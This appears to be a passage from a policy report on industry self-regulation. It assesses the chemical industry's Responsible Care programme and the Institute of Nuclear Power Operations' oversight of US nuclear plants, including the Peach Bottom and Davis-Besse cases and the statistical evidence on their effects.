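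Pollution rules again served as the instrument. A company legally required to cut certain hazardous air pollutants can meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it is more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that these rules were unlikely to affect accidents directly. A company might comply by burning waste gases before they leave the plant, which would not prevent falls or a build-up of pressure in a tank. The researchers then estimated how many accidents member plants would have had outside the programme.

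| Type of accident | Estimated yearly accidents per 100 member plants without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

There are good reasons to doubt the estimated 69% fall in serious accidents, which would be extraordinary for a programme with no penalties. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The estimates are also inconsistent. The accidents in the table's second row are a subset of those in the first, yet their estimated rate without the programme is higher, so at least one of those rates must be substantially wrong.

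Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with similar non-member plants, and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so the estimate implies a fall of a little under 30%, from 2.25. Matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record, but this smaller figure is more believable.

Even a 30% fall in accidents would be much better than the programme's record on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attributed the difference to what companies stood to gain. Accidents destroy a company's own equipment and raise its insurance and legal costs. The researchers estimated the property damage from a typical accident at $26m, so preventing 0.66 accidents per 100 plants would have saved the 1,037 member plants about $180m a year. Managers could also make plants safer fairly cheaply by paying more attention,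 and workers had an obvious interest in helping. Cutting emissions often meant buying new equipment and brought in little money when no law limited the chemical.

In terms of the earlier ten-firm example, many safety measures may have cost a firm less than the $5m a year it would save by adopting them. In that case, chief executives needed a reminder more than a threat. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care worked where the codes already matched members' interests, and we can learn little from it about whether members would have accepted a rule that cost them money.

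Differences in the data may also have contributed. Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to miscount than emissions, which plants estimate and report themselves. A company that began measuring its emissions more carefully after it joined would therefore seem to pollute more. An instrumental variable can't remove this problem, because joining itself would have changed the reports.

The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggested that the programme had helped mainly in its early years or that other firms had caught up. The second explanation is plausible because in 1992 the federal workplace safety agency introduced a process safety standard that covered firms whether or not they were members. The earlier result may also have been partly luck,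 since it rested on only 304 accidents.

### How investors reacted to accidents

Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company cost the others. They searched newspapers for accidents between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone and had not coincided with other important news about the company. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. They followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident.

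Share prices move every day for many reasons, so Barnett and King first estimated how each firm's shares normally moved with the stock market. They then calculated:

*abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement*

If a firm's shares fall by 3% on a day when the market's movement would normally make them fall by 2%, the abnormal return is −1%. The sum of the abnormal returns over the five days shows how much investors thought the accident would cost the firm.

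The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. Before Bhopal, an average accident also cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, that loss rose to about 1.1%. After 1989 it was close to zero.

Many other things changed around 1990, and the improvement may partly reflect fading memories of Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for fading memories and found that the time since the disaster explained little. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less damage to the rest of the industry. When another firm had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. A general improvement in investors' mood would not easily explain this pattern, so the programme probably had some effect on how investors reacted.

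The study measured how share prices changed after an accident, so it doesn't show that the programme made plants safer. A programme could reduce shareholders' losses without preventing any accidents. Investors may have come to see an accident at a member company as bad luck instead of a sign of danger throughout the industry. They would have been right if members had become safer, but they may have been responding to good public relations.

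Barnett and King leaned towards public relations as the explanation, because earlier studies had not found that members cut their pollution faster than non-members. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved an emergency centre that put rescue crews in touch with chemical experts. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that his earlier fears were gone and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. But the share prices fit either explanation. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, and they were writing before Finger and Gamper-Rabindran published their accident study.

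If public relations was the cause, it could have weakened members' reason to police each other. In the ten-firm example, a safety measure cost $10m a year and was worth $23m to the industry, mostly because an accident would cost each of nine rivals $200m. If better publicity cut each rival's loss to $50m, the measure would be worth only 0.01 × ($500m + 9 × $50m) = $9.5m a year to the ten firms. Even a perfectly united industry would then reject it, although the danger to people living near the plants would be unchanged.

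### Outside certification

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside audits. Membership no longer set a company apart. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Academic criticism may also have contributed to the decision. Barnett and King wrote that the programme's leadership changed partly because of articles on its failure to reduce pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members.

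Lenox presented further research on the programme that year. Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He also pointed out that the UN's Johannesburg summit had recognized Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Neither the reforms nor the recognition showed that members had cut their pollution faster than other firms in the 1990s, but researchers could now test the effects of the reforms.

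From 2005, members had to pay accredited firms to audit their headquarters and plants. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. A company could follow the association's own standard or RC14001, which combines it with ISO 14001. The trade magazine Quality Digest reported that members also had to provide performance figures for the association to publish on its website. The auditors checked that a company had procedures for setting goals, carrying them out and correcting failures, but did not require it to keep its emissions below any particular level.

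Two studies compared how members and outsiders changed after the certification requirement took effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Emissions were falling at both members' and outsiders' plants, and in an earlier draft they found that certification had not changed the pace of the decline at members' plants relative to the others.

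Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This is weaker evidence because serious accidents are rare. At the rate in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the sample of 10,315 yearly observations would contain only about 130, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Emissions are a better test because plants report them every year.

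King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would help the public tell clean firms from dirty ones and allow the association to punish violations. Certification may not have done more because a polluting plant can have excellent paperwork, auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them, and the association had to be willing to act on what the auditors found. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggested in their 2014 draft that companies already had enough reason of their own to follow the safety requirements. Outside audits of management systems have sometimes had better results. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, in which plants certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified plants did.

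### The industry's figures and the rules in 2026

The American Chemistry Council presents a much better picture of the programme. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reported that since 2017 members had reduced the most serious category of process safety incidents by 24% and employees' injury and illness rate by 26%. It also counted more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reported that members' sulfur oxide emissions intensity had fallen by 39% since 2017 and their greenhouse gas intensity by 14%. These figures compare members with their own past, the easiest of Harrison's three baselines.

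The American Chemistry Council says its members' worker safety rate is three times better than that of the chemical business overall and five times better than that of US manufacturing. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences in size, products or management that existed before firms joined. Raw accident rates from 1988 to 2001 don't show the programme's effect either, and the comparison reverses depending on the measure. Member plants had about 40% more serious accidents per plant than non-member plants. But they averaged 264 workers, compared with 102 at non-member plants, in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's overlapping sample, so they had only a little over half as many accidents per worker.

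The association still worries about the industry's shared reputation. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* quotes the association's chief executive, Chris Jahn, as saying that any incident in the industry "gives us a black eye", whether or not the company involved is a member.

Members today must sign the guiding principles, report their performance and follow codes on product safety, process safety and security. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, they must also pass an independent audit against either that standard or RC14001. In February 2026 the Canadian association agreed to make the same certification the only option for its members, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). Participation is still a condition of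 membership in the US association, so a company that refuses can lose its membership. The US association's list of accountability measures includes audits and public reporting but no fines.

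## Institutional case study: how INPO supervises nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams into its members' plants, grades what they find and shows the grades to the companies' insurer. It cannot fine its members. Michael Morris, then chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, said in 2010 that INPO was "80 percent more serious" than any other organization he was involved with, according to Claims Journal.

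### Founding

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, which recommended strict federal standards but also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. Until then they had kept largely to themselves, and officials remembered each one as an "island unto itself" (Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994).

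Membership has been universal since INPO began, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) gives the number of members as 22. Their dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors they have, pay for most of INPO's budget of about $110m, or roughly $5m a member. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, so the companies INPO inspects also oversee it. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board but has no management role.

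INPO has about 375 staff. Utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months. They also expected to send another 650 people on short assignments in 2025. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency can rarely do. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, thought this had let INPO avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors (*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report).

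### One evaluation cycle

When the oil spill commission looked at INPO, INPO's teams inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and a third came from other companies for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week writing its report. It might then spend another week going through the report with INPO's president.

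On site, the team follows maintenance jobs, checks protection against radiation and fire, and runs control-room crews through emergencies in a simulator. When possible, it also watches a reactor start up, shut down or refuel. The team compares what it sees with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which INPO writes with the industry's help and which are often stricter than federal law. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want managers to aim only at satisfying a list. The team also assesses managers, for instance on whether supervisors correct sloppy work when they see it.

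The visit ends with an exit meeting, where the team tells the utility's chief executive what it found. Team leaders often add subjective remarks about problems they sense but can't yet prove. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told members that 20 evaluators had spent two weeks at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York and had listed five strengths and two areas for improvement. The company then has to write down what it will do about each weakness, and the next team checks whether it has done so.

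The chief executive also learns the plant's grade. INPO began assessing overall performance in 1983 because utility managers wanted to know how their plants compared with INPO's standards. Grades run from 1 (excellent) to 5, which INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defined as performance that substantially reduces the margin of safety. At plants graded 3 or 4, leaders tended to set low standards and staff tended to lack basic knowledge in several areas.

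In 2021, INPO began alternating full reviews with smaller visits, so each plant still has one or the other about every two years. Full reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators and involve 18 to 25 people. Smaller visits have a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if a plant is doing badly. Between visits, an INPO employee follows the data from about six plants and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO also evaluates each company's head office every six years. Under the new system, INPO spends less effort on good plants but depends more on figures that the plants supply.

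### Training and incident reports

INPO's members must also keep their training programmes accredited, renewing every six years (every four in 2007). In 2007 this covered 12 kinds of job, from reactor operators to chemistry technicians. The utility first evaluates its own programme, and then a team from INPO and the industry visits. A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the decision, and it can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Each sitting board has five members, and no more than two may come from utilities. The others come from universities, from training in other industries and from a list of people nominated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Because outsiders hold a majority, the industry has given up more control over accreditation than over any other part of INPO's work.

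INPO shares incident information only among its members. Plants must report equipment failures and mishaps to INPO, whose analysts look for patterns and send warnings to all members. The analysts also post lessons on a private website, with the plant's name removed. The most serious warnings become standards that evaluators check. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, and its teams later reviewed what each plant had done. INPO also uses the reports to decide where to send specialists. When main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, it began visits devoted to generators.

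INPO's warnings can still fail to reach the operators who need them. In December 1983, INPO wrote to its members about operators at several plants who had wrongly moved control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. It sent a fuller report in 1984. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, the training coordinator put this report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986, operators there made a similar mistake. A reviewer who visited afterwards found that the plant's training covered the subject and doubted that poor training had been a major factor, so reading the report might not have prevented the error.

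### What makes a utility respond

INPO makes chief executives answer to each other for their plants' grades. At its annual conference, INPO's president tells them every site's grade in a private meeting, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain on the spot what went wrong. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had the top grade, 1, and most of the rest had a 2. Only 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4, or about seven to ten of the 66 sites, so a weak plant was conspicuous. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1, a grade that a former senior nuclear manager compared to an Academy Award. Other companies may also lend staff to a struggling plant.

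The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants, decontamination and the cost of interrupted power. NEIL sees INPO's ratings and charges less for the highest-rated plants. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, which no company has tried to do. According to the oil spill commission, NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping a utility that left INPO. A company that resigned would therefore risk losing its insurance, whereas a chemical company that resigned from Responsible Care kept most of the benefits of membership. But NEIL's policies cover losses on the site, and a federal law limits what operators owe for an accident, so premiums based on those policies give a company no reason to consider the full harm to its neighbours.

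If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. INPO's last resort is to suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, it had never suspended a member.

The NRC, which can close a plant, backs up INPO's supervision. The two share operating data and meet regularly, but INPO keeps each plant's grade and report confidential. A low grade is not in itself a breach of federal rules, but if INPO's staff discover a breach, INPO first tells the utility. If the utility doesn't report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of it.

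### Peach Bottom before the shutdown

The details of how INPO deals with a failing member are usually secret. Peach Bottom is an exception because the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, sent the NRC a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, and years of earlier correspondence (Austin 1988).

INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They told John Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they tried to enforce high standards.

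INPO came back early, in December 1985, and rated the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The team had recorded 431 shortcomings and caught some workers reading unauthorized material, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group TMI-Alert. The executives were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent Everett another letter. In April 1986, a small team checked on progress, and Pate met both men privately after the mistake with the control rods.

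In October 1986, INPO evaluated the plant again and raised its grade to 4. The evaluators saw progress in some areas, but the number of findings had fallen only slightly, from 26 in 1984 to 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986. They also blamed poor guidance and supervision of operators for 20 mishaps over the previous 22 months.

Late that year, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when nothing improved, went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the regulator received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered a shutdown on 31 March. One reactor was already closed for refuelling, and the company had 36 hours to shut down the other. Investigators had found that for at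 least five months, control-room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. They concluded that the plant's managers knew or should have known.

### The letter to the board

After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO to set up a panel of experts to advise on the plant's recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan focused on the operators, who would receive special training, undergo psychological assessments and commit to a new code of conduct.

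Pate thought this diagnosis was wrong. On 28 August he told a committee of the company's board that operating crews at every American plant had much the same abilities and pride in their work, so Peach Bottom's troubles must come from its management. He said the plan might satisfy the NRC, but any improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC's commissioners were also unimpressed when they met the executives in September. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. At a meeting in October, Everett asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

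In December, Pate asked to see the records of the company's own investigation into the sleeping operators. Austin resisted but eventually agreed that an INPO manager could read them. They were about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews, which nobody had summarized. At least one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, fights with rubber bands and workers who locked themselves in a shack to sleep.

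Pate sent the board committee a 12-page letter on 11 January 1988. He called the conduct at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held the head office responsible. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences, and that the new organization left most of the same managers in charge. Pate asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC, and he supplied copies for every director.

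Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April. TMI-Alert attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The letter probably mattered, because it told the directors that the problem lay with the people who reported to them. But the directors had other reasons to act. The company was spending an extra $5m a month on replacement electricity, and state officials ordered it to cut its rates by $37m a year until the plant reopened. The NRC had also refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant.

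In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25m. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, said this was the agency's largest penalty ever for a utility and that it had also fined individual operators for the first time. The NRC let the company restart the plant in April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

### Did INPO act early?

INPO recognized Peach Bottom's decline 27 months before the shutdown but did not stop the reactors, which ran for more than a year after INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade, in December 1985. The oil spill commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown and that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order at Peach Bottom. The original documents contradict both statements in this case. The grade led to letters and meetings, and the NRC acted on the engineers' tip.

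The NRC acted no faster. According to TMI-Alert, an inspector saw an operator dozing in 1985 and brought no charge. In June 1986 the NRC criticized the plant's management but praised its operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately that November, just as INPO was delivering its improved grade.

Neither INPO nor the NRC discovered the sleeping, which had begun by about the time of INPO's October visit. A team that arrives on an agreed date for two weeks is unlikely to catch a crew that sleeps on the night shift. The engineers from General Electric could see it because they worked the same shifts. Pate, however, thought that their presence had probably made the operators behave worse, and he warned the company that its plans for extra independent monitors were excessive and would undermine its own managers. He may have been right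 that the operators resented the engineers, but the engineers had detected a problem that INPO and the NRC missed.

INPO also seems to have left its stronger powers unused before the shutdown. It had identified the right problem years earlier, but Pate's chronology lists repeated approaches to Everett and Austin and none to the board until August 1987, when the board's committee asked for a briefing. The company's directors became involved only after the regulator had closed the plant. NEIL had been entitled to see INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, so any pressure from the insurer was not enough to turn the plant around either.

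Peach Bottom is a single case and can't show how INPO usually performs. It left a public record because private warnings had failed. If a warning persuades a chief executive to fix a plant, the correspondence stays private.

### Rees's argument

Rees considered INPO a surprising success and called its method "communitarian" regulation. In his account, the accident at Three Mile Island turned isolated companies into a community with a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves. INPO puts that idea into words, and members enforce it to protect their shared reputation. This resembles Gunningham's "industrial morality".

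A good deal of evidence supports this view. Companies lend INPO hundreds of skilled people a year, open their plants to competitors' staff and accept standards that go beyond the law. Fear of the NRC alone wouldn't easily explain this, because a company could satisfy the regulator by obeying the regulations. One chief executive said that the private meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

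Peach Bottom is harder to fit into the theory. Pate appealed to Everett and Austin for more than two years to accept responsibility, but embarrassment and shared values had little effect. The company changed course after it had lost its plant and its leaders had lost their jobs. The oil spill commission described the case as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout", which suggests that later executives had more to fear than their peers' disapproval. Morris said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately". Because the NRC and NEIL have stood behind INPO for most of its history, nobody has seen how well peer pressure would work alone.

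### The case against secrecy

INPO argues that its evaluations depend on confidentiality. Employees have to tell visitors from other companies what is wrong with their plant, and they might say less if a newspaper or an opposing lawyer could read the report. Members therefore agree not to pass reports to outsiders and try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. Pate's private letters were blunt, which gives this argument some support.

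Because INPO kept its grades secret, Peach Bottom's neighbours had no way of knowing in 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant the worst possible grade. In September 1988 the state of Pennsylvania ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on the plant, and the company appealed. Joseph Rhodes, a member of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988), objected to "regulatory oversight in secret", referring to private meetings between the company and the NRC. Zech denied that the NRC had acted in secret. Rhodes held up INPO as a better example, saying that Pate had wanted his letter disclosed. But Pate had marked the letter confidential and had asked the company to share it only with the insurer, the co-owners, the directors and the regulator.

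The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether a body that depends on the industry for money can judge it impartially. INPO could answer that it helped force out the leaders of a large member company, but outsiders can't check whether it treats other members as strictly.

The argument that confidentiality protects candour applies most clearly to interviews and to the subjective remarks at exit meetings. A grade reveals much less about who said what, and INPO already shows it to rival executives and the insurer. Grades sometimes become public, as when Bradshaw mentioned that Nine Mile Point had a 2. But publishing every grade could lead companies to argue over them and evaluators to soften them, and the executives and the insurer who see them now have their own reasons to keep them private. While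 grades stay private, independent researchers can't test whether plants with poor ones go on to have more accidents, so they have to judge INPO from the reactors' operating records.

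## Performance data: did INPO make reactors safer?

US reactors have become much more reliable since the utilities founded INPO in 1979. The median reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 1998, 1999 or 2000. These figures appear in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), in which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, combined data from INPO and the NRC.

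Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods rapidly enter the core and stop the nuclear reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but it also strains the equipment and depends on safety systems that could fail. Fewer scrams therefore mean fewer chances for a small fault to become a serious accident.

| Indicator | Early value | Later value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, median reactor | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
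| Unplanned shutdowns, all US reactors | 285 (1988) | 44 (2018) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| Share of potential output available, median reactor | 62.7% (1980) | 93.4% (2018) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| Combined radiation dose of all workers, per reactor | 178 person-rem (1996) | 118 person-rem (2005) | NRC |
| Forced outage rate (roughly, the share of time lost to breakdowns) | 7.5% (1996) | 2.4% (2005) | NRC |

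The average radiation dose per worker fell to about an eighth of its former level over 40 years. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the yearly average number of significant events, meaning mishaps with serious implications for safety, had stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

Progress was uneven. The forced outage rate rose to 10.7% in 1998, nearly two decades into INPO's work, then fell to 4.2% within two years. Shutdowns have declined more slowly since the 1990s. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 between 2011 and 2026, or about 50 a year.

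Some of these figures are poor measures of safety. Refuelling takes about a third as long as it did in the 1990s, which raises a plant's output whether or not the plant is safer. Engineers measure safety more directly by estimating how often a reactor's core would suffer damage, given how often faults occur and safety equipment fails. The Nuclear Energy Institute ran the NRC's models of six types of reactor with older and newer failure data, and the estimated risk fell by an average factor of 4.3. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from 9.8 to about 1.5 in 100,000 per year. Better modelling can't explain the fall, because the models were the same in both cases. But the models assume that a plant complies with every regulation, which plants don't always do.

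The lack of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, pointed out that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Suppose that 100 reactors had run for 40 years, each with the older and higher risk estimate for the Westinghouse design:

*expected core-damage accidents = 100 × 40 × 0.000098 ≈ 0.39*

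*chance of none = e*<sup>−0.39</sup> *≈ 68%*

With the newer estimate, the chance would be about 94%, so four decades without a core-damage accident were likely even if reactors had not improved.

### Many causes at once

Every American nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. This makes INPO's effect hard to separate from that of the NRC, which changed its own methods over the same years. The NRC put at least two resident inspectors at each site, made plants report serious events immediately and published more data on their performance. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years.

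INPO and the NRC often pushed for the same changes. US utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators for training operators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, although the number of reactors grew by only about two-thirds. By then INPO was accrediting training programmes, and the NRC was also demanding better training. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift towards rules based on estimated risk, but does not measure their separate contributions.

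Closing bad plants could also have improved the averages. The institute checked this for the years after 2000 by recalculating the NRC's indicators without the reactors that had since closed, and found little difference.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, made the most careful study of the years around INPO's founding. They followed 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991 and recorded 5,349 periods of operation, each of which ended in a planned or unplanned outage. A simple count of outages per year would have been misleading, because a reactor that is closed for repairs can't have an unplanned outage. They instead estimated the risk at each moment that a reactor was running:

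*risk of unplanned outage = usual risk after that many days of running × effect of the plant and period × adjustment for recent maintenance*

Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly as they age, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. David and colleagues thought this made ordinary learning an unlikely explanation. This pattern fits the reforms that followed Three Mile Island better, since many of them took years to complete.

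The riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 had a statistically significant reduction, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern, but David and colleagues thought this explanation implausible because the safest plants had not become riskier. INPO's supporters would expect the pattern because INPO put pressure on poor performers, but one would also expect it from a regulator that closes bad plants. David and colleagues said their results could not definitively show how much the reforms had contributed.

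Two details in the study suggest that outages are a limited measure of safety. Peach Bottom's two reactors had no significant reduction in outages between the first period and the last, despite INPO's years of private warnings and the long shutdown. And before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was the one at that plant that later escaped damage. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at the other reactor.

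Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates INPO's effect. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. That research is Khan's 1998 master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, which linked a computer model of INPO to an existing model of a utility. Such a simulation can show how INPO might help plants learn from each other, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about that learning.

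Foreign reactors are the obvious substitute for a comparison group. Benson (2019) found in *Unbundling the Atom* that US plants were substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies. INPO might be one reason, but countries also differ in their regulators, reactor designs and electricity markets. Benson also measured reliability, which only partly reflects safety.

INPO's own files might allow a better test. Its teams visit plants at different times, so a researcher could check whether plants improve more after a visit than similar plants still waiting for theirs do over the same period. This would measure the effect of a visit but miss any effect INPO has on all plants at once.

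### The sale of half the reactors

Researchers have had more success studying another possible cause, changes in reactor ownership. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not, allowing for differences in size and technology. INPO and the NRC supervised both groups, so the comparison cancels out any effect they had on all reactors equally. The method can therefore isolate the effect of a sale, but it can't measure INPO's effect.

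The sold reactors later had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Meanwhile, the plants produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points according to the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. The safety estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

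They were also fragile. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found much smaller effects. The effect on initiating events was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about how much the sales improved safety, but neither found that the sales made it worse.

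Hausman's proposed explanation matters for judging INPO because it doesn't require pressure from other companies. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so in a competitive market its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops, and therefore has a reason to prevent the small failures that cause shutdowns. Hausman added that this incentive depends on a regulator who can close an unsafe plant, and that it may disappear if the owner is about to close the plant anyway.

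### Davis-Besse

A reactor can run smoothly while it becomes dangerous, as Davis-Besse did before workers discovered corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and over several years the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, and the designers had never meant it to bear the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

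The usual indicators gave little warning. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. U.S. reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2002 than in any earlier year in the Nuclear Energy Institute's series. Risk models that assume full compliance would not have revealed the problem either, because the operator, FirstEnergy, had failed to inspect and clean the lid properly.

Rust-coloured particles kept clogging filters in the Davis-Besse reactor building, and a photograph from the 2000 refuelling showed rusty deposits of boric acid on the reactor lid. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

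INPO did not prevent the damage either, although its teams must have visited while the acid was eating into the lid. Because the plant's grades are secret, outsiders can't readily tell whether the evaluators recognized that Davis-Besse was badly managed, as they had with Peach Bottom, or thought it was doing well. The second would be much more worrying, because INPO can pressure a company only after noticing a problem.

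The reactor stayed closed until March 2004. The NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect their lids more thoroughly and fined FirstEnergy $5.45m. In 2004 INPO published principles on safety culture, meaning things like whether managers put safety ahead of production and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. These were sensible responses, but INPO and the NRC had each had years to prevent the near miss.

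### Startups that hesitate to join

Dozens of new companies now hope to build reactors, and most have never built one. In April 2026 Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors to have joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is separate from operator membership.

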